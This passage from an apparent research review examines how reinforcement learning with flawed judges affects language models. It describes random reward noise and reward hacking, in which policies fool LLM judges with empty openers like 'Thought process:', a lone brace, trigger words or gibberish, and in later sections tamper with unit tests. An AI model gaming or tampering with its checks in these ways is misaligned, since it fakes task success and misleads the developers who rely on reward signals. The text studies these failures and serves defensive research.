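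One possible explanation is how GRPO computes advantages. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and the judge reverses the whole group, all eight pass, so the rewards are still identical and every advantage is still zero. Reversing verdicts individually can give such a group a mix of passes and fails, which makes its advantages nonzero. At p = 0.001, a 10% chance of reversing each verdict makes 57% of groups mixed, and fewer than 1% of the passes go to correct answers. With whole-group reversals at the same rate, only 0.8% of groups are mixed, as with a perfect judge, and a tenth of those reward wrong answers over correct ones.

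This explanation doesn't directly apply to the experiments by Lv and colleagues, which used PPO. PPO compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of the group's average, so a group of eight false passes can still change the policy.

Real checkers may fall between the two designs. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Xin (2026), *Are Verifier Errors Independent within a GRPO Group?*, which measured a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on rollouts for the same prompt. Some of that correlation may reflect prompt difficulty.

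*Noise-Corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drops in score. According to Gupta and Joshi, independent random flips lowered scores in that paper by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. The runs had a fixed number of passes through the data, so slower learning meant a lower final score. They also did not use clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the noisy result by about 6 points.

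The runs also included a KL penalty, which can make random errors permanently lower the success rate instead of only slowing training. Random errors shrink the reward for being correct to J but leave the penalty for moving away from the starting policy unchanged. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this has the same effect as keeping a perfect judge and raising the penalty's weight from β to β/J, so a J of 0.5 doubles the weight. As in the earlier coverage example, doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the best penalised policy's success rate from 96% to 13% if the starting rate is 1/1,000. If the starting rate is 20%, the policy can still reach 97%. More training can't recover the loss, because the policy has already reached the best trade-off between reward and penalty.

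None of these experiments clearly tests what random errors do when correct answers are truly rare at the start. Rad and colleagues began at an average of about 13%, where a group of eight answers usually contains a correct one. Some of their problems must have been much harder, but they don't break down their results by starting success rate. Lv and colleagues started lower, at 5%, but their model needed very little guidance to reach 70%. Gupta and Joshi summarize the final losses in Plesner and colleagues and in El Mansouri and colleagues, but give no separate result for problems that the starting model almost never solved. Clay and colleagues created starting rates below 1%, but trained those models with a correct reward. The prediction that noise becomes far more harmful near p = 0.001 therefore comes from arithmetic and still needs an experimental test.

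### Random rewards that improved Qwen models

A model should learn nothing from rewards chosen by coin toss, which have a J of zero. Yet in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

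Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which they argue strengthens Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Clipping can favour common tokens even when the rewards are random. If the limit is 1.28 times a token's old probability, a token that starts at 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.0128, while one that starts at 0.9 never reaches it because no probability exceeds 1. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, but the limit restrains only the increases of rare tokens. *Exploration vs. Exploitation* (2026) disputes this account, finding the effect of clipping too small to provide a learning signal. It also reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which it attributes to the strength of the model.

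A third explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6%, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have memorised, only correct rewards produced stable gains. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 exaggerates what random rewards can do for Qwen. It doesn't explain how random rewards bring out the memorised answers, and clipping could still be part of the reason.

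Clay and colleagues argue that the training prompts also matter. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards between 0 and 1 on either 100 mathematics problems or 10,000 varied chat prompts. When trained on the mathematics problems, the model improved its mathematics scores, as in Shao and colleagues' work. When trained on the chat prompts, it barely improved on one mathematics test and did worse on another, and its choice of words became much more random.

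They repeated the comparison with OLMo 3, an open model that doesn't share Qwen's unusual response to random rewards. When they gave it supervised fine-tuning and then random rewards on a broad set of 10,000 prompts, its scores on tests of arithmetic, general knowledge and following instructions collapsed at around step 400. When they used 100 mathematics problems instead, the damage was mostly limited to mathematics. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 86% to about 32%, while its general knowledge score fell only from about 65% to 62%.

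Clay and colleagues argue that chance rewards fall most often on the policy's most likely answers because it samples those most often. Repeated training on a narrow set of prompts then makes the model more likely to repeat what it already does, which helps if those habits are good. But in GRPO, a common answer's reward also falls below the group's average more often, and the two effects cancel on average. Chance drift could still make the policy settle on one answer, but in Rad and colleagues' model of drift, this leaves the average success rate unchanged, so drift alone can't account for Qwen's gains.

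The OLMo result is also hard to explain this way, because a model that is right 86% of the time should not lose most of its accuracy by committing to its usual answers. The narrow and broad sets differed in both size and subject, so we can't tell from the experiment whether variety or repetition made the difference.

The debate weakens any evidence for a judge that comes only from Qwen models on older mathematics tests. Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-7B with a reward of 0.025 for each of 40 phrases such as "we know that", whether or not its answer was correct. It peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, then declined as its reasoning grew too long to finish. When the reward came from real verdicts, reversed on 40% of questions, the peak was 72.02%, less than two points higher. Training failed when 50% were reversed, which shows that the verdicts had some influence, but most of the rise from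 5% accuracy needed no information about which answers were correct.

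## What happens when the judge's errors follow a pattern the model can learn?

Unlike a random error, a patterned error depends on something in the answer, such as a stock phrase. If training teaches the policy to write that phrase, the judge will make the error more often. A judge that was almost always right at the start of training can therefore end up almost always wrong, even though it hasn't changed.

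### Why accuracy measured before training does not hold

Developers usually test a judge on a fixed set of answers. Suppose these come from the starting policy, π₀, and let e(y) be 1 if the judge gives answer y the wrong verdict and 0 otherwise. The error rate under the trained policy, π, is an average over the same answers, with each one weighted by how much more likely training has made it:

error after training = average over π₀ of [π(y) / π₀(y)] × e(y)

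By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two average squares. This limits how bad the judge can become:

error after training ≤ √(D × mean squared error before training)

D is the density-ratio coefficient, the average of [π(y) / π₀(y)]² over the starting policy's answers. It equals 1 if training changes nothing and grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Since e(y) is always 0 or 1, the mean squared error is the error rate.

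Suppose 0.1% of the starting policy's answers follow an empty pattern that the judge always accepts, and the judge makes no other mistakes. It is then 99.9% accurate. If training raises the pattern to 94% of answers, the pattern becomes 940 times as common and everything else about 0.06 times as common, so

D = 0.001 × 940² + 0.999 × 0.06² ≈ 884

The bound is √(884 × 0.001), or 0.94. The actual error rate reaches this bound, rising from 0.1% to 94%, because the judge is wrong about every answer that follows the pattern. So D and the starting error rate alone can't give a tighter bound.

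The bound is the highest the judge's error rate can go, and the actual rate may be lower. If the judge got a random 0.1% of its verdicts wrong, its error rate would stay at 0.1% however far the policy moved. The error rate reaches the bound only if training shifts probability onto the judge's mistakes, which happens when those mistakes are the easiest way to earn reward.

A larger test set may not reveal the problem. If the pattern appears in 0.1% of answers, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no example, and a single example would look like an isolated error. A KL penalty may not prevent the policy from shifting toward the pattern either. Raising the pattern's frequency from 0.1% to 94% requires a KL divergence of about 6.3, which subtracts 0.25 from the reward at the penalty weight of 0.04 used in *DeepSeekMath*. On a problem that the policy almost never solves, the same increase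 adds about 0.94.

There is some evidence of this drift in real judges. Gupta and Joshi cite *Variation in Verification* (2026), in which the share of wrong answers a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing them got stronger. That judge had no reference answer, and the answers came from different models rather than one model in training. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how far fixed tests understate the problem during reinforcement learning.

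### Errors planted in an arithmetic checker

To study patterned errors in a controlled setting, Egashira and colleagues deliberately added them to a perfect checker for an arithmetic task. Each problem was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps with DAPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers per problem.

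In some runs, the checker accepted near misses, meaning wrong answers within 10% or 100% of the true value. In others, it accepted any answer that contained a trigger word, either "Certainly" or "python". In a third group, it rejected correct answers because they used, or did not use, a LaTeX marker for displayed formulas. Other runs had random errors, for comparison. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were truly correct on 500 new problems.

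| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with the marker | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
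| Accepts answers within 100% | 66.9 | 50.8 |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the harmful outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse.

In a delay, the true reward lags behind that of a clean run but ends up close to it. The paper counts random errors and patterned rejections as delays. This is generous for OLMo, since random rejections left it 13.5 points below the clean run after 500 steps. Longer training might have closed the gap, but the experiment doesn't show this.

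In a plateau, the true reward rises and then levels off too low. When the checker accepted near misses, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. The answers in nearly every group then received the same reward, so learning stopped, as it does when every answer fails. But here the training reward is close to its maximum, so a developer watching it would see no sign of a problem.

Even the improvement before a plateau may overstate what the model learned. Without any training, Qwen's success rate rises from 20.6% to 53.3% when the sampling temperature drops from 1 to 0.6. A policy can therefore gain more than 30 points just by becoming less random, and the "Certainly" run ended only 11 points above 53.3%.

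In a collapse, the true reward falls, sometimes to almost zero. After training with a judge that accepted the word "python", Qwen had a success rate of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training.

The three outcomes held up across three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. The one partial exception was a near-miss run with Dr. GRPO, where the plateau did not last. The true reward was level until about step 200, then began to fall slightly as the model wrote more answers that were close but wrong.

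### Why one word stalled training and another ruined it

Besides appearing in the answers, the trigger words changed how the models answered. After "Certainly", the model worked through the sum step by step, mostly correctly. After "python", it wrote a short program and then made up the program's output, because it could not run code. In one example, the true answer was 79.637 and the invented output was about −33.05.

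Correct answers without "python" still passed, so the checker never directly penalized good arithmetic. But at the start, the policy's ordinary answers passed only about a fifth of the time, while answers with "python" always passed. Training therefore moved the policy towards writing code, and once nearly every answer contained the word, the reward gave no signal to restore the arithmetic.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a pattern. They score the policy's answers with the perfect checker, compute each answer's advantage within its group, and average the advantages of the answers that contain the pattern. A positive value means answers with the pattern tend to be better than average at the real task. Suppose one answer in a group of four is correct. Its advantage is 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.58. A phrase that appears in the correct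 answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 0.58, while one that appears only in wrong answers has −0.58.

They then tested phrases of three words. From 10,240 answers by the untrained OLMo model, they picked phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers. They trained a separate model for each of the 30 phrases with a positive conditional advantage and for about a quarter of the 119 with a negative one, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of these runs show the range of results:

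| Phrase | Share of starting answers | Conditional advantage | True success rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were common or fairly rare at the start, because learning the task also made these phrases more frequent. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The policy trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions over and over instead of answering.

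Rarer phrases with a negative value mostly disappeared, and training went on almost as if the checker were perfect. Egashira and colleagues say this happened because the true reward does not reinforce these phrases. That can't be the whole reason, because their checker rewarded every answer containing the phrase. The phrases probably became less likely because updates on other answers change the same parameters.

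In Gupta and Joshi's summary, the drop in accuracy follows the product of conditional advantage and starting frequency. The examples don't support such a simple rule. The products for "reason step by" and "let me verify" differ only by a factor of two, but one run ended at 2% and the other at 89%. The experiment also gives no direct evidence about patterns as rare as the one in the 0.1% example, because its rarest phrases appeared in about 5% of answers, 50 times as often.

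### Why a low starting error rate gave no safety

"Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's starting answers, so the checker that accepted it began with a false-positive rate of at most about 15%. OLMo still reached 87.4% with a checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random, a rate at least three times as high.

Egashira and colleagues found a more surprising case when they changed the checker to accept near misses on only one side of the true value, either above or below. This checker accepted nothing that the two-sided checker would have rejected, so its starting error rate was lower, but the outcome was worse, especially for OLMo.

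They suggest that the one-sided tolerance pushed the policy to overestimate or underestimate. With a true value of 79.637 and a tolerance of 10% on both sides, the true value is in the middle of the accepted range, so aiming for it is the safest way to pass. If the tolerance is only on the upper side, the checker accepts fewer wrong answers, but all of them are too high. The accepted range then runs from 79.637 to about 87.6, and the safest target is about 83.6.

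In all these runs, the checker accepted the planted pattern every time. Real judges are less consistent. When the checker accepted answers with "python" only 80% of the time, learning was much slower, but the models no longer collapsed completely. Qwen got worse at first, then began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, training was close to normal, probably because the policy could learn to solve these sums almost 90% of the time, which earns more reward than a trick that works half the time. On harder problems, trying to solve them earns less reward. Which of the judge's mistakes a policy exploits depends partly on how the reward for exploiting them compares with the reward for solving the problem.

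### Real judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered the problem when one of their training runs failed. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model that was given the question, a reference answer and the policy's response. During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and its KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply. The policy had learned to write only the opening of a solution, such as "Thought process:", and the judge accepted it. Gupta and Joshi report that 94.26% of outputs had become this phrase, which is the source of the 94% in the worked example. The example's 0.1% starting share is an assumption.

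Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten responses with no content, some of them openers and others just punctuation or a blank space. Across five sets of questions, the 72-billion-parameter judge accepted the opener "Thought process:" 67% to 91% of the time. The same model was 94.3% accurate on VerifyBench, a public test of judges that uses human-checked labels. An accuracy score is weak evidence of how a judge handles answers that the test hardly contains, and few people would think to include a response with no content.

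Choosing judges by this score could make the problem worse. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family was less accurate on VerifyBench, at 89.1%, but accepted the empty responses only 12.6% of the time on average, compared with 66.8% for the larger model. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models combined good accuracy with relatively low acceptance of empty responses, while smaller and larger models did worse on one or the other.

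Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found a similar mismatch after trying to improve a judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. With an untuned 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the trained model averaged 57.3 on six tests, compared with 55.0 for the rules alone.

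Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge on about 20,000 examples of good verdicts. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, the judge now recognised 62% of the correct answers, up from 49%, and 73% of its acceptances were right, up from 68%. In training, though, the reward from the fine-tuned judge jumped around step 450, while the reward that GPT-4o gave to the same policy's answers fell steeply. The policy's best score before the collapse was 55.6, hardly better than with the rules alone. When they repeated the experiment on general science questions, the policy's best score was 35.9, slightly below its starting score of 36.4.

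The policy had learned to submit either long strings of gibberish or a single character, such as an opening brace. In one case, the correct answer was 0.3 and the policy submitted only "{". In its written explanation, the judge filled in the number from the reference answer, treated the brace as the set {0.3}, and concluded that the two answers were equivalent.

xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge, did not have this problem. It returns a verdict directly, whereas a generative judge writes out its reasoning first. At every reported checkpoint up to step 550, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts, and the policy's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 6.9 to 21.7. In a separate test with 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answers, xVerify-3B accepted 0.4% on average, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tuned generative judge.

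Huang and colleagues recommend discriminative judges based on this evidence. They argue that when a judge writes out its reasoning, an answer has more chances to mislead it. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, because xVerify-3B was also fine-tuned, had twice as many parameters and was more accurate on the fixed answers. Another fine-tuned generative judge, general-verifier, did not lead to hacking in their runs, and on one mathematics dataset it raised the policy's score from 58.7 to 60.6.

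The untuned judge's success also needs explaining, because it accepted near-empty answers, such as a lone brace, 23.6% of the time, not much less than the fine-tuned judge's 29.5%. Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit it, but a policy with the same starting point did find the brace when trained against the fine-tuned judge. The prompts may have made a difference, since only the fine-tuned judge saw the original question. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, their large judge's acceptance of empty responses on school word problems fell from 87.6% to zero.

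Chance may also have played a part. Gupta and Joshi report that in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2026), only 5 of 10 training runs with the same judge collapsed on mathematics problems. A single run that doesn't collapse is therefore limited evidence that a judge is safe.

Using GPT-4o as the trusted judge adds some uncertainty. It agreed closely with human annotators on 1,000 ordinary answers, but Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." as an answer to 53.6% of school word problems. If it also accepted some of the policy's tricks, the true decline was larger than the measured decline.

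### Rejections that the policy learns to avoid

Wrong rejections that follow a pattern usually do less damage, because the model can earn more reward by avoiding the pattern while still doing the task. Egashira and colleagues tested an extreme case in which the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language-identification program misclassify its answers. Both models then recovered on the arithmetic task, but neither gave the readable English answers a developer might want.

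Avoiding one of the judge's errors can also affect how a policy responds to another. In another run, the checker rejected English answers and also accepted wrong answers in other languages if they contained "Certainly". Qwen's switch to Chinese kept it from writing that word, so its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

Avoidance works only if there is another way to express a correct answer. If the checker rejects every answer in some subject, the policy gets no signal from those problems and cannot improve at the subject by training on them. Real checkers fall between these extremes. On the science questions, Huang and colleagues' rule-based checker recognised only 47% of correct answers. The policy trained with it scored 41.4, compared with 45.0 when general-verifier rechecked the rejected answers. In *TinyV* (2026), another paper that Gupta and Joshi summarise,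 correcting natural rejections raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

### Errors that the policy cannot trigger

A wrongly accepted pattern does little harm if the policy never produces it. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. This model never wrote "python" during training, and its results matched those of a clean run. The same checker flaw had almost completely destroyed the other Qwen model's ability to do the task.

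Some patterns are also hard for the model to produce reliably. When the checker accepted any answer whose length was within a certain range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and the error only delayed training. The model exploited this error more when the range was around 300 tokens, close to the length its answers reached in clean training.

Other errors depend on the prompt, which the policy can't choose. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies programming problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. The weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed the score on held-out problems by only 0.2, and wrong acceptances did not become more common over 800 steps. Wrong answer keys do more harm, because they reward a particular wrong answer and penalise the right one. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026),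 the wrong keys came from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

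## Which of a judge's mistakes will a model exploit, and how soon?

A model usually first exploits the mistake that earns it the most rewards per training step at the start of training. How soon it does this also depends on the rest of the training setup, especially on how often the model can earn the same reward without exploiting a mistake.

### Exposure

Training can reinforce a mistaken pass only if the policy writes the faulty answer and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues multiply the rates of these two events to get a pattern's exposure:

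exposure = rollouts per step × propensity × false-positive rate

Propensity is the share of the policy's answers that follow the pattern. The false-positive rate here is the share of problems on which the judge accepts that pattern. Exposure is then the expected number of answers per training step that follow the pattern and are rewarded.

In one run with 256 rollouts per step, the starting policy answered with a lone opening brace 2.46% of the time, and the judge accepted the brace on 69% of problems. Its exposure, the expected number of accepted rollouts per step, was about 4.3. The policy wrote only "Thought process:" 0.66% of the time, and the judge accepted that on 86% of problems, for an exposure of about 1.5. The policy exploited the brace first, even though the judge accepted "Thought process:" at a higher rate.

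Exposure predicts which flaw a policy will find, while Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage concerns how much the flaw then harms the real task.

### Planting fourteen patterns

To test the prediction, Lyu and colleagues needed a policy that sometimes wrote such answers. Their starting model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never did. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers matched any of the 14 patterns in the study, which included stray symbols, gibberish, bare claims that the answer is correct, and fake system messages.

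They therefore planted the patterns with a short supervised phase, training the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three versions of the starting policy so that every pattern had each dose once. Without this rotation, propensity and false-positive rate might have been correlated, for instance if judges tend to accept formats that the policy already produces often.

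Before any reinforcement learning, they submitted each pattern to seven judges as the answer to 471 problems. They also sampled each starting policy 4,000 times on each of two problem sets to measure its propensities. The hard set contained problems the original model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy set those it had solved five to seven times.

Of the 36 main runs, 24 covered every combination of four judges, three starting policies and the two problem sets. Nine tested three other judges on the hard set, and three were controls that used a policy with no planted patterns.

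The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the pattern it exploited first had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of the 12 runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 of them, it ranked highest on neither factor.

Lyu and colleagues recorded predictions in advance and tested them in ten further runs. Six runs used only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The patterns were paired so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. In the other four runs, a rule rejected one pattern outright, like a rule a developer might add after finding a flaw. The table counts the runs in which each measure correctly predicted which pattern came first.

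| Measure | 12 main runs | 6 runs with two patterns | 4 runs with one pattern blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Propensity alone | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The 12 main runs share three starting policies, so they are not fully independent. Each of the six runs with two patterns had its own starting policy, which makes those runs stronger evidence that both factors matter.

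The false-positive rate does better on the broader question of whether the policy will exploit a pattern at all. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher false-positive rate than a randomly chosen unexploited one 93.7% of the time, and a higher exposure 97.4% of the time. A developer who can't sample the policy would still learn a lot from testing the judge on known tricks.

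Ordinary accuracy did not help, and if anything the policy exploited the more accurate of these four judges more often. The clearest case comes from the experiments of Huang and colleagues, where fine-tuning made a judge more accurate but also led to a collapse. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the untuned judge. When training on hard problems started from the same three policies, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the untuned judge in one.

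Huang and colleagues measured a much smaller gap over near-empty answers in general. An average over many similar strings can hide the one string that training will reinforce. As in their runs, only the fine-tuned judge was given the question, so the comparison still doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the weakness.

Some judges gave the policy almost nothing to exploit. xVerify-0.5B-I, a small relative of the robust judge in Huang and colleagues' study, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Lyu and colleagues also audited Qwen3.8-27B, a model released in 2026, which accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost no other pattern, so they didn't train a policy against it.

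### How long a rare pattern takes

In the main runs, each pattern that came first had collected between 234 and 804 rewards before its rate of exploitation clearly rose. If a pattern needs a roughly fixed number of rewards, doubling its exposure should halve the wait, and the runs fitted this well. Lyu and colleagues' fitted curve is approximately

step of onset = 281 / exposure^1.03

An exposure of 2 gives an onset near step 138, and an exposure of 4 gives one near step 68. In the six runs with two planted patterns, onset came at about two-thirds of the step the curve predicted. All six onsets still fell inside the prediction windows, but the windows were wide, with one running from step 44 to step 153.

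In the main runs, the policy exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. The original model's exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted every patterned answer. If the fitted curve is extrapolated to 0.03, exploitation would begin after about 10,000 steps, whereas these runs lasted 300. That exposure is far outside the range of the data, but the estimate is consistent with the three control runs, which showed no exploitation. So the experiment shows which pattern a policy comes to exploit once it produces several fairly often, but not how such patterns arise in a policy that starts without them.

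The threshold of 1.92 is specific to this setup, not a general safety limit. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a research post by the AI training company Prime Intellect, describes runs in which far rarer patterns became common. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word in each run.

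| Rewarded word | Share of starting stories with the word | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

With 128 rollouts per step, "Tuesday" had an exposure of only about 0.2, yet it appeared in 47.7% of stories by step 100. The learning rate probably explains part of the difference, since it was 100 times the one Lyu and colleagues used. A model can also add a word to a story and still write the story, but a model that outputs only a brace gives no solution.

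The wait grew more slowly here than exposure fell, since the starting share for "copper" was a fifth of the share for "midnight", but the wait only rose from 18 steps to 45. The lowest shares are rough estimates, because they correspond to one, two and three stories out of 640. The table supports the claim that a rate well under 1% may be enough for a model to exploit a pattern, given a high learning rate and a word it can add without penalty. This is weaker than Prime Intellect's conclusion that no pattern is too rare to be exploited.

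### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, every case of exploitation occurred on the hard problems. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the problem set. In seven of those pairs, the policy exploited a pattern on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns on the easy set had exposures as high as 9.4 and still did not spread.

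The judges accepted the patterns equally often on both sets, but a pass tends to earn a larger advantage on hard problems, where the exploit is often the only answer in its group that passes. In these runs, a lone pass in a group of eight has an advantage of 2.47. If four honest answers also pass, the exploit's advantage is only 0.72.

Early in training, the exploitable judges passed on average 19% to 23% of all answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of all answers to easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems, about 2.6 times its advantage of 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the ratio would still be about two.

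Rejected exploits count too, and including them gives a more complete measure. A pattern's push, meaning how strongly training favours it overall, is roughly

push = propensity × (false-positive rate − average pass rate)

before any division by the standard deviation. This is the rule from the earlier softmax example, applied to a whole pattern instead of a single answer. Take a pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time. On hard problems, where about 21% of all answers pass, it does much better than average and becomes more common. On easy problems, where about 64% pass, it does slightly worse than average, so training makes it rarer.

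In a secondary analysis, Lyu and colleagues tested this measure with the division included. It separated exploited from unexploited patterns better than exposure did (99.3% compared with 97.4%), mostly because it gave low scores to the patterns that never spread on easy problems.

The two problem sets also came from partly different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. The gap in advantages remained when Lyu and colleagues looked only at problems from one source, but they did not train a model on those problems alone.

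In a second set of runs by Prime Intellect, the model learned to exploit a hidden reward sooner when the visible task was very easy or too hard. The model had to write short texts that met up to nine formatting rules, and the hidden reward was for using the word "silver". When the task was moderately hard and the model could keep improving at it, the word took 77 steps to appear in half of the responses. It took 47 steps when there was only one rule, which the model met from the start, and 38 when the model had to meet every rule at once and almost never did.

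The difference probably comes from how the rewards combine. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an honest answer and an exploit earned the same single reward, so a policy that already succeeded gained nothing by switching. The word "silver", by contrast, earned a bonus on top of the task reward. Once every response met the visible rule, only the bonus made rewards differ within a group. These appear to be single runs, so the smaller differences between them could be due to chance.

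### Later exploits and patches

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the second pattern replaced the first after 10, 20 and 130 steps. Before training, the second pattern's exposure was between 0.9 and 1.5, too low to predict exploitation on its own.

The average pass rate explains the takeover. Once lone braces fill nearly every group, the average pass rate is close to 69%, the rate at which the judge accepts them. Another brace then does only about average, while "Thought process:", which the judge accepts 86% of the time, does better than average and becomes more common. In all six of the study's runs with a later exploit, the new pattern had a higher false-positive rate than the one it followed. But a pattern can spread only if the policy still writes it. In one run, a pattern with a 90% acceptance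 rate had already disappeared from the policy's answers, and the first exploit remained dominant.

Blocking a single pattern may do little to stop a policy from exploiting the judge. Lyu and colleagues tried this in four runs. In two, they blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run. The policy exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 in the other.

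Exposure was wrong only once, in one of these last two runs. It pointed to a pattern that the judge accepted 30% of the time, but the judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so the pattern was barely better than average and never spread.

### When the starting rate does not predict the onset

Results from coding tasks seem at first to contradict the importance of propensity. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 GRPO runs with two Qwen3 models (0.6 and 4 billion parameters) on programming problems with a deliberate loophole. The policy could tamper with the tests in one group of tasks, and in the other it could pass by fitting only the examples in the prompt. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts were hacks.

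A policy that hacked more often at the start sometimes reached the onset later than one that hacked less often. The onset time for the same starting policy also varied widely with the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of rollouts.

With more rollouts per problem, the onset came earlier. The exposure formula predicts this because it includes the number of rollouts per step. Going from 16 to 64 rollouts on each of 16 problems raises the total from 256 to 1,024 per step and quadruples the exposure of every pattern. But onset is measured in steps, so a run with 64 rollouts per problem could reach it in a quarter as many steps after sampling the same number of rollouts. The result therefore doesn't show that larger groups are riskier for a fixed sampling budget.

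Starting with easy problems also made hacking begin earlier than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order groups the hard problems at the end, where correct answers are rare and offer little competition to a hack. This explanation agrees with Lyu and colleagues' finding about hard problems. The earlier hacking is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of an easy-first curriculum.

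Lyu and colleagues rank patterns within one run, where the problems, learning rate and competition from honest answers are the same for every pattern, while Deng and colleagues compare whole runs that differ in all three. A pattern can therefore have the highest exposure in its own run and still spread later than a less common pattern in another run.

They also measure different starting rates. Deng and colleagues count an attempt to tamper with the tests as a hack even if it fails to earn the reward. Their rate is closer to propensity than to exposure, because it leaves out how often attempts succeed.

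This distinction mattered when Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two small models write access to the code that tested their programs. Many rollouts tampered with the tests from the first step, but most of these attempts failed because the altered tests still rejected the models' own wrong programs. After about 10 steps, the models mostly went back to trying to solve the problems. From about step 25, they tampered again, now in a way that reliably passed, and this soon became the dominant behavior. The starting rate of attempts was high, but exposure was low until the attempts began to work.

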